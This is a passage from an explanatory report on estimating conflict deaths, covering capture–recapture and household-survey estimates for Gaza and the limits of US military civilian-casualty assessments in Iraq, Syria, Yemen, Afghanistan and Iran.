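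The estimate depends on honest lists and sound matching, because every model uses the same names. eRaider argues that families had reasons to report people who had fled, disappeared or died of other causes. The study acknowledged that some people presumed dead might be prisoners in Israel. The lists may also depend on each other, which could bias the estimate in either direction. A family that has already registered a death at a hospital has little reason to fill in the form, which would make the estimate too high. Families with no survivors would make it too low, because no one is left to report their deaths.

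Dulce Rubio and colleagues reanalysed the lists in February 2026, mainly to better handle records that lacked details such as age or sex. The earlier study had filled in these gaps before fitting its models, which can bias the result. Rubio and colleagues estimated 59,441 deaths (50,708 to 68,173). They describe this as about 26% above official statistics, but they must have used an official count larger than 38,000, because 59,441 is more than 50% above that.

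### Household surveys

A household survey can estimate deaths without a list of the dead. In the usual design, researchers divide the territory into small areas and select some at random, with each area's chance proportional to its number of households. They then interview the same number of households in each selected area. An area with 400 households is twice as likely to be selected as one with 200, but each of its households is then half as likely to be interviewed, so every household has the same overall chance of being interviewed. Interviewers list everyone who lived in the household before the war and ask what happened to each person.

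The sample has to represent the population. Doctors Without Borders surveyed 2,523 of its own workers in Gaza and their relatives, and found a death rate about five times the pre-war rate. This finding is useful evidence about those families, but researchers can't apply it to the whole territory, because medical charity workers may live in safer or more dangerous places than other people.

Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, report the first survey of this war designed to represent everyone in Gaza. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, teams from a Palestinian research centre interviewed 2,000 households, ten in each of 200 areas. Only 58 households refused. The households interviewed had 9,729 members just before the war, of whom 393 had since died violently.

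Each person in the sample stood for a little over 200 Gazans. Scaling up the sample gives 85,200 violent deaths, but it contained too many men and too many small households, so the researchers adjusted the weights until it matched Gaza's population by age and sex, home district, household size and type of dwelling. That reduced the estimate to 75,200, with a 95% interval of 63,600 to 86,800, or about 15% either way. If the researchers had picked the same number of people one at a time, the interval would have been about 10% either way. It is wider mainly because one bomb can kill several people in a household and more next door, so deaths cluster, as the harmful strikes did in Khan and Gopal's sample.

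The survey also estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths, 8,540 more than expected without the war. That contradicts earlier projections that indirect deaths would be several times the violent ones, at least for the period up to January 2025, before famine conditions developed.

### Who could not be interviewed

A household survey misses households in which everyone died, because nobody is left to answer. The Gaza survey also missed households whose only survivors were under 16. Nobody knows how many households were missed in these ways. Asking people about brothers and sisters who lived elsewhere could recover some of these deaths. An Iraqi survey asked about both household members and siblings. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* estimates 200,000 violent deaths up to mid-2011 from the household reports and 140,000 from the sibling reports. The intervals overlap, but the gap shows how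 much an estimate can depend on which question is asked.

Interviewers for the Gaza survey could not enter North Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they looked for people displaced from those places in the shelters and tents of Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah, the two districts they could reach. Between 449,000 and 494,000 people were still in the closed areas. If death rates there were higher than among those who left, the estimate could rise by 7% to 27%. The survey also treated an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

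Other errors could make the estimate too high. A family split between two tents has two chances of being interviewed, and both halves might report the same death. If families that lost someone were more likely to split up, the survey would count too many deaths.

Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University, and Mark Zlochin, an independent researcher, raised the possibility of double counting in the Gaza mortality survey by Spagat and colleagues in a letter to The Lancet Global Health (summarised in Steigman 2026, *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*). They could test the survey in detail because Spagat and colleagues had published their data and code. They found from GPS records that survey teams mostly visited homes along main roads and almost entirely left out side streets, according to Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study,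 warn of possible double counting*.

Their most serious objection concerns two of the ten interview teams. Zlochin writes in The Jewish Chronicle that a team labelled Gaza9 carried out about 8% of the interviews but recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths. Its households averaged 3.7 people, compared with 5.5 in the population, and had unusually few children. The other team, Gaza3, found about twice the death rate of the rest of the sample and even smaller households. Without these two teams, the estimate drops by more than a fifth, and its margin of error includes the Ministry's count.

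Spagat and colleagues had already reported that leaving out Gaza9 alone would lower the estimate to 64,100 (54,100 to 74,100). They explained that the team had worked in heavily bombed areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. Location can't easily explain everything, though. Zlochin notes that in one place Gaza9 recorded deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team a few buildings away recorded none. But leaving out the teams that found the most deaths is bound to lower the estimate, and it would be wrong to do so if those teams had worked in the worst-hit places. The criticism is a good reason to trust the figure of 75,200 less, but it doesn't show that the Ministry's count was complete.

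### Comparing the estimates with the Ministry's count

| Estimate | Period | Violent deaths (95% interval) | Ministry count | Share missing from the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaluddine and colleagues | To 30 June 2024 | 64,260 (55,298–78,525) | About 38,000 | 41% |
| Dulce Rubio and colleagues | To 30 June 2024 | 59,441 (50,708–68,173) | About 38,000 | About 36% |
| Spagat and colleagues | To 5 January 2025 | 75,200 (63,600–86,800) | 49,090 | 35% |

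The survey's agreement with the capture–recapture studies is meaningful because the survey used none of the Ministry's data and the methods have different weaknesses. But both methods may miss families with no survivors, so their agreement can't rule out an undercount.

The official count had risen to 74,812 by 5 December 2026, according to *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026), from the Palestinian news agency WAFA. The agency also says that thousands of bodies remain under rubble or on roads. The new total includes almost two more years of deaths than the survey's 75,200, so the similarity of the two figures doesn't mean the Ministry has confirmed the survey's estimate.

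Assuming that the Ministry still misses 35% of deaths would also be a mistake. Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, estimate total deaths by dividing reported deaths by a reporting rate, the share of deaths that reach the official count, and treat that rate as uncertain. With a rate of 65%, today's count would imply about 115,000 deaths. But crews have recovered 859 bodies since the October 2025 ceasefire, and some of those people probably died before the survey. As officials add these earlier deaths to the count, the reporting rate rises, and a correction based on the old rate becomes too large.

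### Civilians, strikes and software

None of these studies established how many of the dead were fighters. The Gaza survey estimated that 56% of those who died violently were women, children or people over 64, most of whom were presumably civilians. The other 32,900 were men aged 18 to 64, about 16,300 more than the number of women of that age who were killed. If civilian men had died at the same rate as women, most of those 16,300 would have been fighters. But civilian men may have run greater risks, for example by searching for food or digging people out of rubble, so this is only a rough estimate.

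Assigning the deaths to particular strikes is even harder. Capture–recapture estimates how many people are missing from the lists, but not who they were or where they died, and the Gaza survey did not ask where deaths occurred. Surveys can sometimes divide deaths among the warring parties. In *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*, families named a responsible party for 79% of violent deaths. But the survey recorded only 72 such deaths, and a family may not know whose aircraft dropped a bomb.

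Neither method can show whether AI was involved. Comparing total deaths before and after an army adopted a targeting system would not isolate the software's effect, because the intensity of the fighting and the rules for strikes might have changed too. Even if nothing else had changed, a survey with a margin of error of 15% could easily miss a 10% fall in deaths. Matching casualty lists against Lavender's output could show how many of the people it marked had died, but outsiders don't have that output.

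### Choosing a method

A verifier should use these methods to check claims about a campaign's total toll or to estimate how much an official count leaves out. Capture–recapture requires at least two lists of names, preferably three or more, compiled separately and detailed enough to match. A survey requires access to the population and a death rate high enough to measure. If a campaign killed one person in 10,000 in a country of 90 million, such as Iran, 9,000 people would die, but a survey sample the size of the one in Gaza would be expected to include only about one of those deaths.

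Incident records are better for a small campaign, a disputed strike or a harm rate, since they give the date, place and names that a verifier can compare with a strike log. Of these sources, only they could link a death to a decision made with software.

Capture–recapture can still help show how complete the incident records are. If a monitor's files include 60% of the names on an independent hospital list, they probably cover about 60% of the deaths. Researchers can also match incidents instead of people, as *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) does to estimate unreported incidents at sea and the deaths in them. The same approach, applied to two monitors' files on air strikes, could estimate how many harmful strikes neither had recorded. Dividing the estimated total of harmful strikes by the number of strikes in the military's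 log would give a harm rate. But monitors often read the same news reports, so their files would overlap more than independent files would, and the estimated rate would probably be too low.

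## Reading a military's own casualty assessments

Working out how often strikes harm civilians requires the total number of strikes, which a strike log gives, and the number that harmed civilians. The US military keeps files on the strikes it accepts as having harmed civilians, and since 2018 Congress has required the Pentagon to summarise these cases every year in what officials call the Section 1057 report. The latest, the Department of War's (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), puts the toll for 2025 at 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three air strikes on Yemen. The military counts an allegation only if it passes several tests, and a true allegation can fail any of them.

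### From allegation to official count

Some allegations come from inside the military, as when a pilot or an imagery analyst notices a civilian in the rubble. The rest come from residents, journalists, social media and monitors such as Airwars. Under rules that the Pentagon issued in December 2023, a team at the regional command called a civilian harm assessment cell handles them in stages:

1. The cell checks that the allegation includes a date, a time and a specific location, and some indication that harm occurred and that US forces may have caused it. If details are missing, the cell should try to get them from the source.
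2. In an initial review, staff search military records for an operation that fits. If they find none, the command can close the case.
3. A unit that took no direct part in the strike gathers the available evidence and judges whether US forces "more likely than not" harmed civilians.
4. A commander approves the assessment, sends it back or orders a fuller investigation, which can also examine why the harm occurred.

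*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation review ordered by Congress, reports that officials interpret "more likely than not" as a probability of 51%.

The best evidence of the stage at which the military rejects cases comes from an earlier version of this procedure. After requests and lawsuits, the New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reprints the newspaper's articles about them. The military had accepted 216 of the allegations, or about one in six. Of the roughly 1,100 it rejected, about a quarter lacked basic details such as a specific location. More than half failed because staff found either no matching strike or too many possible ones. The military therefore rejected most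 of these allegations before anyone watched a video of the strike.

Many of these rejections may have been correct, since some allegations are false and other air forces were bombing the same region. But Times reporters rechecked 80 assessments and found a dozen in which staff had failed to identify a place that was easy to find online or had apparently searched the wrong one. In April 2017 an Iraqi news outlet reported that coalition aircraft had killed more than 30 people in Siha, in west Mosul. Staff dismissed the report a week later because Siha was not among the "known districts of West Mosul". The reporters found it on Google Maps, spelled "Sihah". The 80 assessments included many with high reported tolls, so the dozen errors can't be used to calculate an error rate for the whole archive.

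In another case, an officer looked into a report that a strike had hit a funeral in Mosul. He searched the log and found no strikes within 100 metres of the closest cemetery. But Muslim mourners usually gather at home, and a video with the first reports showed the entrance to a house. Staff noted that they could not open the video link. The reporters found another copy in five minutes, and the family's death certificates helped confirm that the strike had killed 11 people.

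Even staff who look in the right place depend on an accurate strike log. McNerney and colleagues found that some units typed their entries by hand. At the sites the Times visited, logged coordinates were often more than 500 yards from the impact, and in one case five miles away. One assessor wrote that the logs "shouldn't be used to identify strikes" and recommended checking the aircrews' own reports, which staff rarely did. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, told the newspaper that the logs had since improved but gave no details.

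Airwars' *U.S. declares its military actions worldwide killed no civilians in 2022* (2024) describes what can result from such a mismatch. The U.S. military rejected an allegation about a strike on a Syrian village in June 2018, saying it had carried out no strikes in the area. It reopened the case months later, after Human Rights Watch investigated, and accepted more than five years after the strike that it had killed 12 civilians. Ten of them were children, according to Airwars' records.

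Full assessments seldom involved much investigation. In the 1,311 files, investigators visited one strike site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. Central Command said its staff might be unable to do either in hostile territory, so they relied mainly on video. After a strike on the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul in January 2017, they had 1 minute and 22 seconds of footage. It showed no civilian casualties, and they rejected the allegation. In September 2020, after years of questions from the Times, the Pentagon acknowledged that the strike had killed 16 civilians.

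The military may also undercount casualties in the allegations it accepts. About 37% of the accepted allegations came from earlier ground investigations by journalists or aid and rights groups, and for those the official tolls roughly matched the outside ones. In the other accepted cases that the Times checked, it found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged. The largest gap was at Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet that US forces bombed in July 2016. A military investigation concluded that the attack might have killed between 7 and 24 civilians, but Times reporters collected names and documented more than 120.

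### What an empty video frame proves

The RAND review explains why video so often misleads assessors. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 officials, officers and aid workers and studied a random sample drawn from more than 3,000 military documents. They cite an earlier study of 21 cases in Afghanistan, which found that assessments based on aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 cases where investigators on the ground later found them.

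Suppose that witness accounts and photographs make it 60% likely that a strike on a house killed a civilian, and that the military's video shows no casualties. If video misses 19 of every 21 such cases and never shows a casualty that did not occur, the probability becomes:

(0.6 × 19/21) ÷ [(0.6 × 19/21) + 0.4] = 58%

The video barely changes the probability, and the allegation still meets the official standard. To bring the probability below 50%, video would have to reveal the casualties in more than a third of such cases. If the strike had hit a car on an open road, where a camera might reveal casualties nine times out of ten, footage showing none would cut the probability from 60% to 13%. The Afghan figure comes from a small group of cases and older cameras, but no overhead camera can film through a collapsed roof.

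McNerney and colleagues found that assessors often treated the two situations alike. When US forces had hit a building and military footage showed no casualties, they tended to reject the allegation. In practice, they required proof of harm from the military's own sources, a higher standard than "more likely than not".

In March 2017, US forces bombed a school near Raqqa that they believed held 30 Islamic State fighters. The military rejected reports of civilian deaths because it had no images confirming them. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission then interviewed local people, including victims' relatives, and learned that civilians had been living in the school. The military changed its finding in 2018. In several other cases, it reversed a rejection after finding more of its own footage, so the first assessors had not seen everything the military held.

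A 2018 Joint Staff review, which the RAND researchers also cite, suggests how many people this blind spot affects. Military sources helped identify 168 of 191 accepted incidents in the war against Islamic State, yet reports from outside the military accounted for 58% of civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Cameras are good at detecting harm to one or two people in the open but much worse at detecting casualties from strikes on buildings, which tend to kill more people.

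Staff also struggled to find the evidence the military did have. Michael McNerney, the review's lead author, told Army Times (2022) that the Pentagon's handling of the data was "a hot mess", with spreadsheets scattered across shared drives. Some assessors couldn't access the classified network that held the official damage assessments. One official had to fly to another country to collect a hard copy of a video database. After one intense series of strikes in Iraq, a team of ten had to reconstruct three days of attacks to work out whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building.

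Strikes that troops called in self-defence, or in defence of local allies, were the hardest to reconstruct because they skipped much of the usual planning. An Air Force officer who reviewed the strikes said that by late 2018 the main US special operations task force in Syria was classifying about 80% of its strikes as self-defence.

### Wrong targets in the files

The assessments are particularly poor at recording misidentification, or mistaking civilians for fighters. The military's files listed it as a factor in 4% of accepted cases. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilians killed or injured. The true gap could be much smaller or larger, because the newspaper did not choose its sites at random and found both the impact point and witnesses for only 35 accepted cases, six of which involved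 misidentification as a major factor.

Military records repeat the attackers' mistakes, though, which is a reason to expect a gap. In a dissenting footnote to the Joint Staff's review, former Pentagon adviser Larry Lewis and a colleague wrote that misidentifications were likely to be systematically undercounted because so few troops were on the ground. Lewis later worked on the RAND review, so the two reviews are not fully independent on this point.

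One file describes "white bags" of ammonium nitrate at an explosives factory. They were most likely bags of cotton at a gin. Another describes a man dragging a "heavy object" into a building in Ramadi. Analysts who watched the footage again on a 62-inch screen concluded that the object was a child.

A wrong name on a list such as Lavender's would cause the same kind of error. Official assessments are therefore least reliable on whether people were correctly identified, which is the most important question for software that identifies people.

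### The report on 2025

The Pentagon's latest report gives each of the three Yemen strikes a line in a table and a short paragraph. All three paragraphs refer to "a significant amount of reliable information", then state that the unit involved interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites because the area was contested. Staff worked from US intelligence, imagery and public reporting.

The entry for the 28 April strike near Saada, which hit a detention centre for African migrants, gives 68 killed and 47 injured in the table but 47 killed and 68 injured in the paragraph.

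| Strike | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 25 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 171 |
| Saada, 28 April (table) | 68 | 47 |
| **Total using the table** | **153** | **243** |
| Saada, 28 April (paragraph) | 47 | 68 |
| **Total using the paragraph** | **132** | **264** |

The dead and injured add up to 396 in both the paragraph and the table, but the paragraph has 21 fewer deaths. The table is almost certainly right, because it matches the report's headline total and Human Rights Watch (2026) also gives 68 killed and 47 injured.

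Three outside groups counted more deaths. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. airstrikes targeting Houthis killed scores of civilians in Yemen* covers a study by Brown University's Costs of War project and the Yemeni organisation Mwatana for Human Rights, whose investigators conducted interviews and collected weapon fragments and death certificates. Middle East Eye (2025) reports Airwars' count. The third group is the Yemen Data Project, which records air strikes in the country. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) gives its figure for injuries.

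| Count | Period | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | Calendar year 2025 | 153 | 243 |
| Costs of War and Mwatana | Trump's second term, to mid-2025 | 208 | 341 |
| Airwars | Mid-March to early May 2025 | At least 224 | – |
| Yemen Data Project | 15 March to 6 May 2025 | At least 238 | 467 |

The two periods differ, but not in a way that affects the comparison. The Pentagon's year includes the last weeks of President Biden's campaign against the Houthis, the group that controls much of Yemen, but all three strikes it accepted took place in April, during President Trump's campaign. The Costs of War study also gives a total of 213 deaths, but that figure goes back to late 2023 and does not belong in this comparison.

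The four counts use slightly different definitions. All cover deaths and injuries, but not damaged farms or lost income. The Pentagon counts only casualties from US-operated weapons and excludes civilians it judges to have lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. More importantly, it lists only cases it has finished assessing, and 15 more incidents in Yemen were still under review on 1 February 2026.

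The 15 open incidents may explain most of the gap. The Costs of War study and the Pentagon give the same death tolls for the two deadliest strikes, 80 at Ras Isa and 68 near Saada. For the other strikes, the study counts 60 deaths and the Pentagon counts 5. If the open incidents killed an average of just under four civilians, they would account for the difference of 55. The Pentagon has not yet ruled on most of the smaller strikes, so it has not contradicted the higher count.

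The agreement on the two largest strikes is weaker confirmation than it looks. Staff who never visited the port could hardly have counted 171 injured people from the air, so they probably took the figure from public reports, which outside investigators may also have used.

The harm rate also depends on the open cases. The Yemen Data Project counted 339 US strikes in the campaign. If each incident in the Pentagon's report was a single strike, the three accepted cases imply that 0.9% of strikes harmed civilians. Accepting all 15 open cases would raise the rate to 5.3%. Both figures exclude unreported harm.

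US forces killed more than 120 people in 2025 in attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to The Intercept, but the Pentagon found no civilian casualties from these strikes in its report. The administration calls the dead narcoterrorists, and the report refers readers to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual for the definitions of civilians and combatants. Human Rights Watch regards the killings as extrajudicial executions. Nobody disputes that these people died, so the zero reflects a legal classification, and a dataset should not record it as an absence of deaths.

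Other entries show that the process can correct old mistakes. The Pentagon now accepts that a ground operation in Iraq in January 2018 killed eight civilians and injured 14, after an assessment that included witness interviews and site visits. It also added a third victim, a teenage boy, to the toll of an April 2018 strike in Somalia after civil society groups supplied new information and staff re-examined the footage with new methods. Such corrections usually start outside the military. The Intercept reported that Central Command acknowledged a January 2019 civilian death in Yemen about five months after Mwatana presented evidence that the man was not a combatant.

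### Telling "no harm found" from "not examined"

A military can report zero civilian casualties after a careful search or without searching at all. In its report for 2022, the Pentagon rejected all 14 allegations from Iraq and Syria. Airwars obtained a list of the 12 it had originally submitted and compared them with earlier press releases. In some cases the coalition had said that it carried out no strikes in the period, and in others that only "legitimate military targets" had died. The coalition set aside six more as potentially outside its authority, of which five were raids alongside Kurdish-led forces and one was a likely British drone strike. The published total did not distinguish between these reasons.

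The wording of an official reply often indicates how far staff got:

| Official wording | What it usually means | How to record the case |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient information | Staff did not examine a strike | Not examined |
| No corresponding strike | Staff searched records but not the site | Not examined, unless the search area and dates are known to be right |
| Under review, or open | No finding yet | Pending |
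| Only legitimate targets killed | Staff accept the deaths but not that the dead were civilians | Deaths, status disputed |
| Not credible, with no reason | Any of the above, or a full assessment | Unknown |
| No civilian harm, with evidence described | Staff looked for harm and did not find it | No harm found, subject to the quality of the evidence |
| No mention | No allegation, or an attack outside the report's scope, such as a CIA strike | Not examined |

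The 2025 report is uneven by this measure. The Somalia section states that the command acted on six allegations, accepting one, rejecting two and leaving three open. For Iraq and Syria, the report gives a zero for 2025 but does not disclose how many allegations staff received. For the June 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear sites, it states that Central Command found no civilian casualties but describes no evidence.

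The same care applies to the 2026 war with Iran. In May Admiral Cooper told senators, "There is one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions." That investigation concerned the school in Minab. He was counting investigations rather than harmful strikes, and munitions rather than attacks, so his statement does not give a harm rate of one in 13,629. His figure may also leave out allegations at an earlier stage, because a formal investigation is only one part of the procedure.

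Airwars recorded reports of civilian harm on every day from the start of the war to the first ceasefire on 8 April, according to The Intercept. An official told the outlet that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, who still had the Yemen cases to finish. Senator Jack Reed's office said in its *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* (2026) that by August the Pentagon had not given Congress a separate account of the Minab strike. For nearly all the strikes on Iran, Cooper's statement is therefore evidence that no investigation was under way, not that nobody was hurt.

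A verifier who receives a rejection can ask which stage the case reached, what area and dates staff searched, how long the video ran after impact, and whether anyone spoke to a witness. The military can answer these questions without revealing an intelligence source.

### When the military's evidence should change a reader's mind

The Pentagon defends its assessments by saying that it has planning data, video and intelligence that outsiders lack, and that adversaries spread disinformation. The government defended its drone figures in much the same way in 2016. Central Command told the Times that Islamic State fighters hid among civilians and used them as shields, which makes it hard to tell whether the dead were fighters or civilians, from the ground as well as from the air.

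The case for relying on a military's own evidence is strongest for a strike in the open. If long, sharp footage shows a lone vehicle on an empty road before and after impact, it should outweigh a secondhand report of a dead family. Military records can also settle whose aircraft was overhead, but a reader still needs some sign that staff checked more than the log. The Pentagon had to reissue its 2021 report after Airwars discovered that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility for strikes by Britain, Australia and other allies.

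Intelligence deserves weight when it is specific to the person who died, such as an intercepted call that places him in command of a unit. A general statement that the building was an Islamic State headquarters deserves much less, because it usually repeats the belief that led to the strike. Outsiders who have managed to see the evidence behind a denial of civilian harm have sometimes found it weak. NPR (2023) obtained confidential documents that revealed flaws in the Pentagon's claim that air strikes during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi had not hit civilians.

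An admission is generally stronger evidence than a denial, since a military has little reason to accept responsibility for deaths it did not cause. An admission is good evidence that a strike harmed civilians, but less reliable evidence of how many it harmed.

An assessment also depends on which video the assessors watched. On 18 March 2019 a US special operations task force bombed a crowd near Baghuz, in Syria. The unit that had ordered the strike assessed it and concluded that four civilians had died. When the Times asked in 2021, Central Command said the bombs had killed 80 people: 16 fighters, the four civilians, and 60 others whose status was unclear. The officer who ordered the strike had relied on a standard-definition drone camera and seen no civilians. A second drone was sending high-definition video of the same ground to the air operations centre in Qatar. Three people who watched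 that footage said it showed two or three armed men near a crowd of women and children. The 2023 rules bar units from assessing their own strikes in this way, but they don't guarantee that the new assessors will see the better video.

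## Why official counts tend to come out low

An officer who watches the less clear of two videos, as at Baghuz, can miss civilian deaths unintentionally. Official counts may also come out low because the military defines civilians narrowly, employs too few investigators or benefits from a low count. Each cause needs a different remedy, since clearer video won't correct a narrow definition and more investigators won't help much if commanders ignore their findings.

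A death is counted only if it passes every stage of the official review, so even honest mistakes tend to make the count too low. Telling whether a low count is due to error or concealment requires other evidence.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The gap with outside counts shrinks where investigators can reach the site | The count stays low even where staff had good evidence |
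| Narrow definitions | Both sides count the same dead but label them differently | The official file omits the dead altogether |
| Too few investigators | Open cases pile up, and findings rise when staff numbers do | Staff had time to check and did not |
| Motive | Internal figures exceed public ones, or staff test only the evidence of harm | Officials publish embarrassing findings without outside pressure |

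### When patrols stopped visiting

Afghanistan's Pech valley allows a rough before-and-after comparison of how much information is missing. US troops lived at outposts in its side valleys from 2006 to 2010, Morgan recounts in *How the war in Afghanistan revealed an evolving drone fleet's mettle*. If villagers said an air strike had killed civilians, a patrol could climb to the site, sometimes within hours, take photographs and talk to the relatives. Marines confirmed the deaths of children in the Korengal valley this way in 2006.

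By the end of 2012 only one outpost remained, and a year later there were none. During this period, disputes over strikes rarely reached a conclusion that satisfied anyone. In September 2013, a strike in Watapur blinded a little girl. The US military acknowledged killing three civilians, but Shahzada Shahid, a cleric President Hamid Karzai appointed to investigate, became convinced that more had died.

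Better cameras only partly replaced the patrols. By 2012 a drone's operators could see a phone in a man's hand or a limp in his walk, but they could not recognise his face. Shahid pointed out that an armed shepherd looks the same from the air as an armed guerrilla. A stronger test would be to compare the share of allegations the military accepted before and after the withdrawal. If that share fell while the quality of the allegations stayed the same, the loss of access would probably be the reason.

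### Counting unidentified men

Definitions matter most when nobody knows who the dead were. Suppose a strike kills two known militants, three women and five unidentified men. Officials will count three civilian deaths if they presume that unidentified men are combatants, and eight if they presume the men are civilians.

In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The Intercept (2014) quotes an official from that report who called the method "guilt by association" and the resulting estimates "deceptive". Airwars reports that some officials took their concerns to the White House, and that the method was thought to date from the Bush administration.

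ProPublica asked the White House about the report, and an unnamed official confirmed a narrower version. The official said that if fighting-age men were in a house where the United States knew people were making explosives or plotting an attack, it assumed that all of them were involved. The official reasoned that such secretive groups admit only people they trust. That is plausible for a bomb workshop but much less so for a family home where a militant is staying, since the family may have had no choice about hosting him.

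A 2013 White House factsheet said it was "not the case" that officials deemed all military-aged males near a target to be combatants, and official summaries repeated the denial in 2016 and 2017. Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised to Divulge More on Drones* (2013) noted that the factsheet did not say anyone had to identify the people killed. The denial is also consistent with officials presuming that these men were combatants unless evidence showed otherwise, which is roughly what the Times had described.

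ODNI has said that it counts unclear cases as non-combatants. This conflicts with a presumption of guilt, unless officials treated standing beside a known militant as enough evidence that someone was a combatant. The practice may also have changed after 2012. A list of how officials classified each person killed, and on what evidence, would settle the question.

Officials also have some discretion over which outside reports count as "credible." The U.S. Government's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes Outside* (2017) reported no discrepancies between its own assessments and credible outside reporting, although the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had counted several more civilian deaths in 2016. With that discretion, the government could make the same statement however large the gap.

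The Council on Foreign Relations notes that military doctrine does not define "military-age," and that in unsecured parts of Afghanistan "fighting-age" could cover any male from 15 to 70. A 15-year-old killed there could therefore be classed as fighting-age, even though a monitor would record him as a child.

### "Enemy killed in action"

In October 2015 The Intercept published the Drone Papers, a set of leaked military slides. Some describe Operation Haymaker, in which US special operations forces hunted members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban in northeastern Afghanistan. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* gives the results for five months of 2012. A "jackpot" is a mission's intended target who was captured or killed.

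| | Ground raids | Air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| People captured | 61 | – |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| Success rate on the slide | 48% | 70% |

The slides label the 155 people killed in air strikes as EKIA, "enemy killed in action". It isn't clear whether that total includes the 19 jackpots, but either way nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets.

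The slides show the label EKIA ("enemy killed in action"), but the rule for applying it comes from the anonymous intelligence source who leaked them. He said the military labelled dead men EKIA unless evidence showed they were not of military age or not enemy fighters. He thought most of the unnamed dead were men or teenage boys, killed in groups because the target might be among them. The Pentagon and the White House declined to comment to The Intercept.

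People who were not the intended target may still have been fighters, since a Taliban commander might well travel with armed men. Officers involved in Haymaker told Morgan that they followed targets for miles along mountain trails and waited until the targets were alone. Some strikes may have happened that way, but that can't have been typical, because the 27 strikes killed nearly six people each on average. The slides show that a count of "enemies" included many people whom the military had not set out to kill, but they don't show how many of the dead were civilians.

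### Too few investigators

In 2022, after the Kabul strike and the New York Times' investigation of the air war, the Pentagon adopted an action plan for preventing and investigating civilian harm. It divided the plan's 11 objectives into 133 actions and meant to complete them by the end of September 2025. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives.

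That was a strict test, because an objective counted as complete only when every responsible part of the department had finished every action. The inspectors found considerable progress up to February 2025. The main text of their report lists seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partly complete, but its appendix lists six as mostly complete and five as partly complete. The Joint Staff maintains that it had completed one objective, setting up a steering committee, by December 2024.

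Some of the problems predate the Trump administration. Officials in 14 parts of the department said they had difficulty hiring qualified people. The steering committee did not assign lead offices for the actions until December 2024, and its tracking tool held inaccurate data. Most commands had set up civilian harm assessment cells, but only a few had practised using them, and the Joint Staff had not given the cells a standard list of questions to answer.

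In February 2025 the Army secretary and the Pentagon's acting policy chief each proposed closing or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the office that trains staff and collects data on civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. The steering committee no longer met, and the Army had ended funding for a shared civilian harm data platform that was due in October 2025. Testers had found the unfinished platform unusable, but the center needed it for three of the nine duties the law assigns it.

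The center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Admiral Cooper told lawmakers that the nine people cut from Central Command's ten-person civilian harm team had moved to new positions, Stars and Stripes reports. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) gives the team's original size as 16 and reports that the command said it needed at least nine of them. The command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign, according to ProPublica, so more than one person may have worked on civilian harm during the war.

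Funding for the plan also fell. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, by a staff member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, reports that the Pentagon had estimated it needed $72.8 million a year. Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, and the Pentagon's request for 2027 appears to include no money for it.

The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended a plan for complying with the two laws that require a civilian harm policy and the center. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied in December 2025 that no plan was necessary because the department already complied: it had named a senior official to take responsibility, and the center still had full-time staff. The office answered that the laws also assign specific duties to the official and the center, and it left the recommendation unresolved. By April 2026 Colby had apparently changed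 his position. Defense One reported that he proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, about 35% of the original number, to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims.

These cuts cannot explain the low counts from Pakistan, Iraq or Syria, which came years earlier. They probably explain part of the backlog from Yemen and Iran, but Cooper's testimony to Congress in May 2026 suggests that staffing was not the only obstacle. He told senators that Central Command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Five days later, according to Just Security, he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing those reports and that only the Minab strike matched a US attack.

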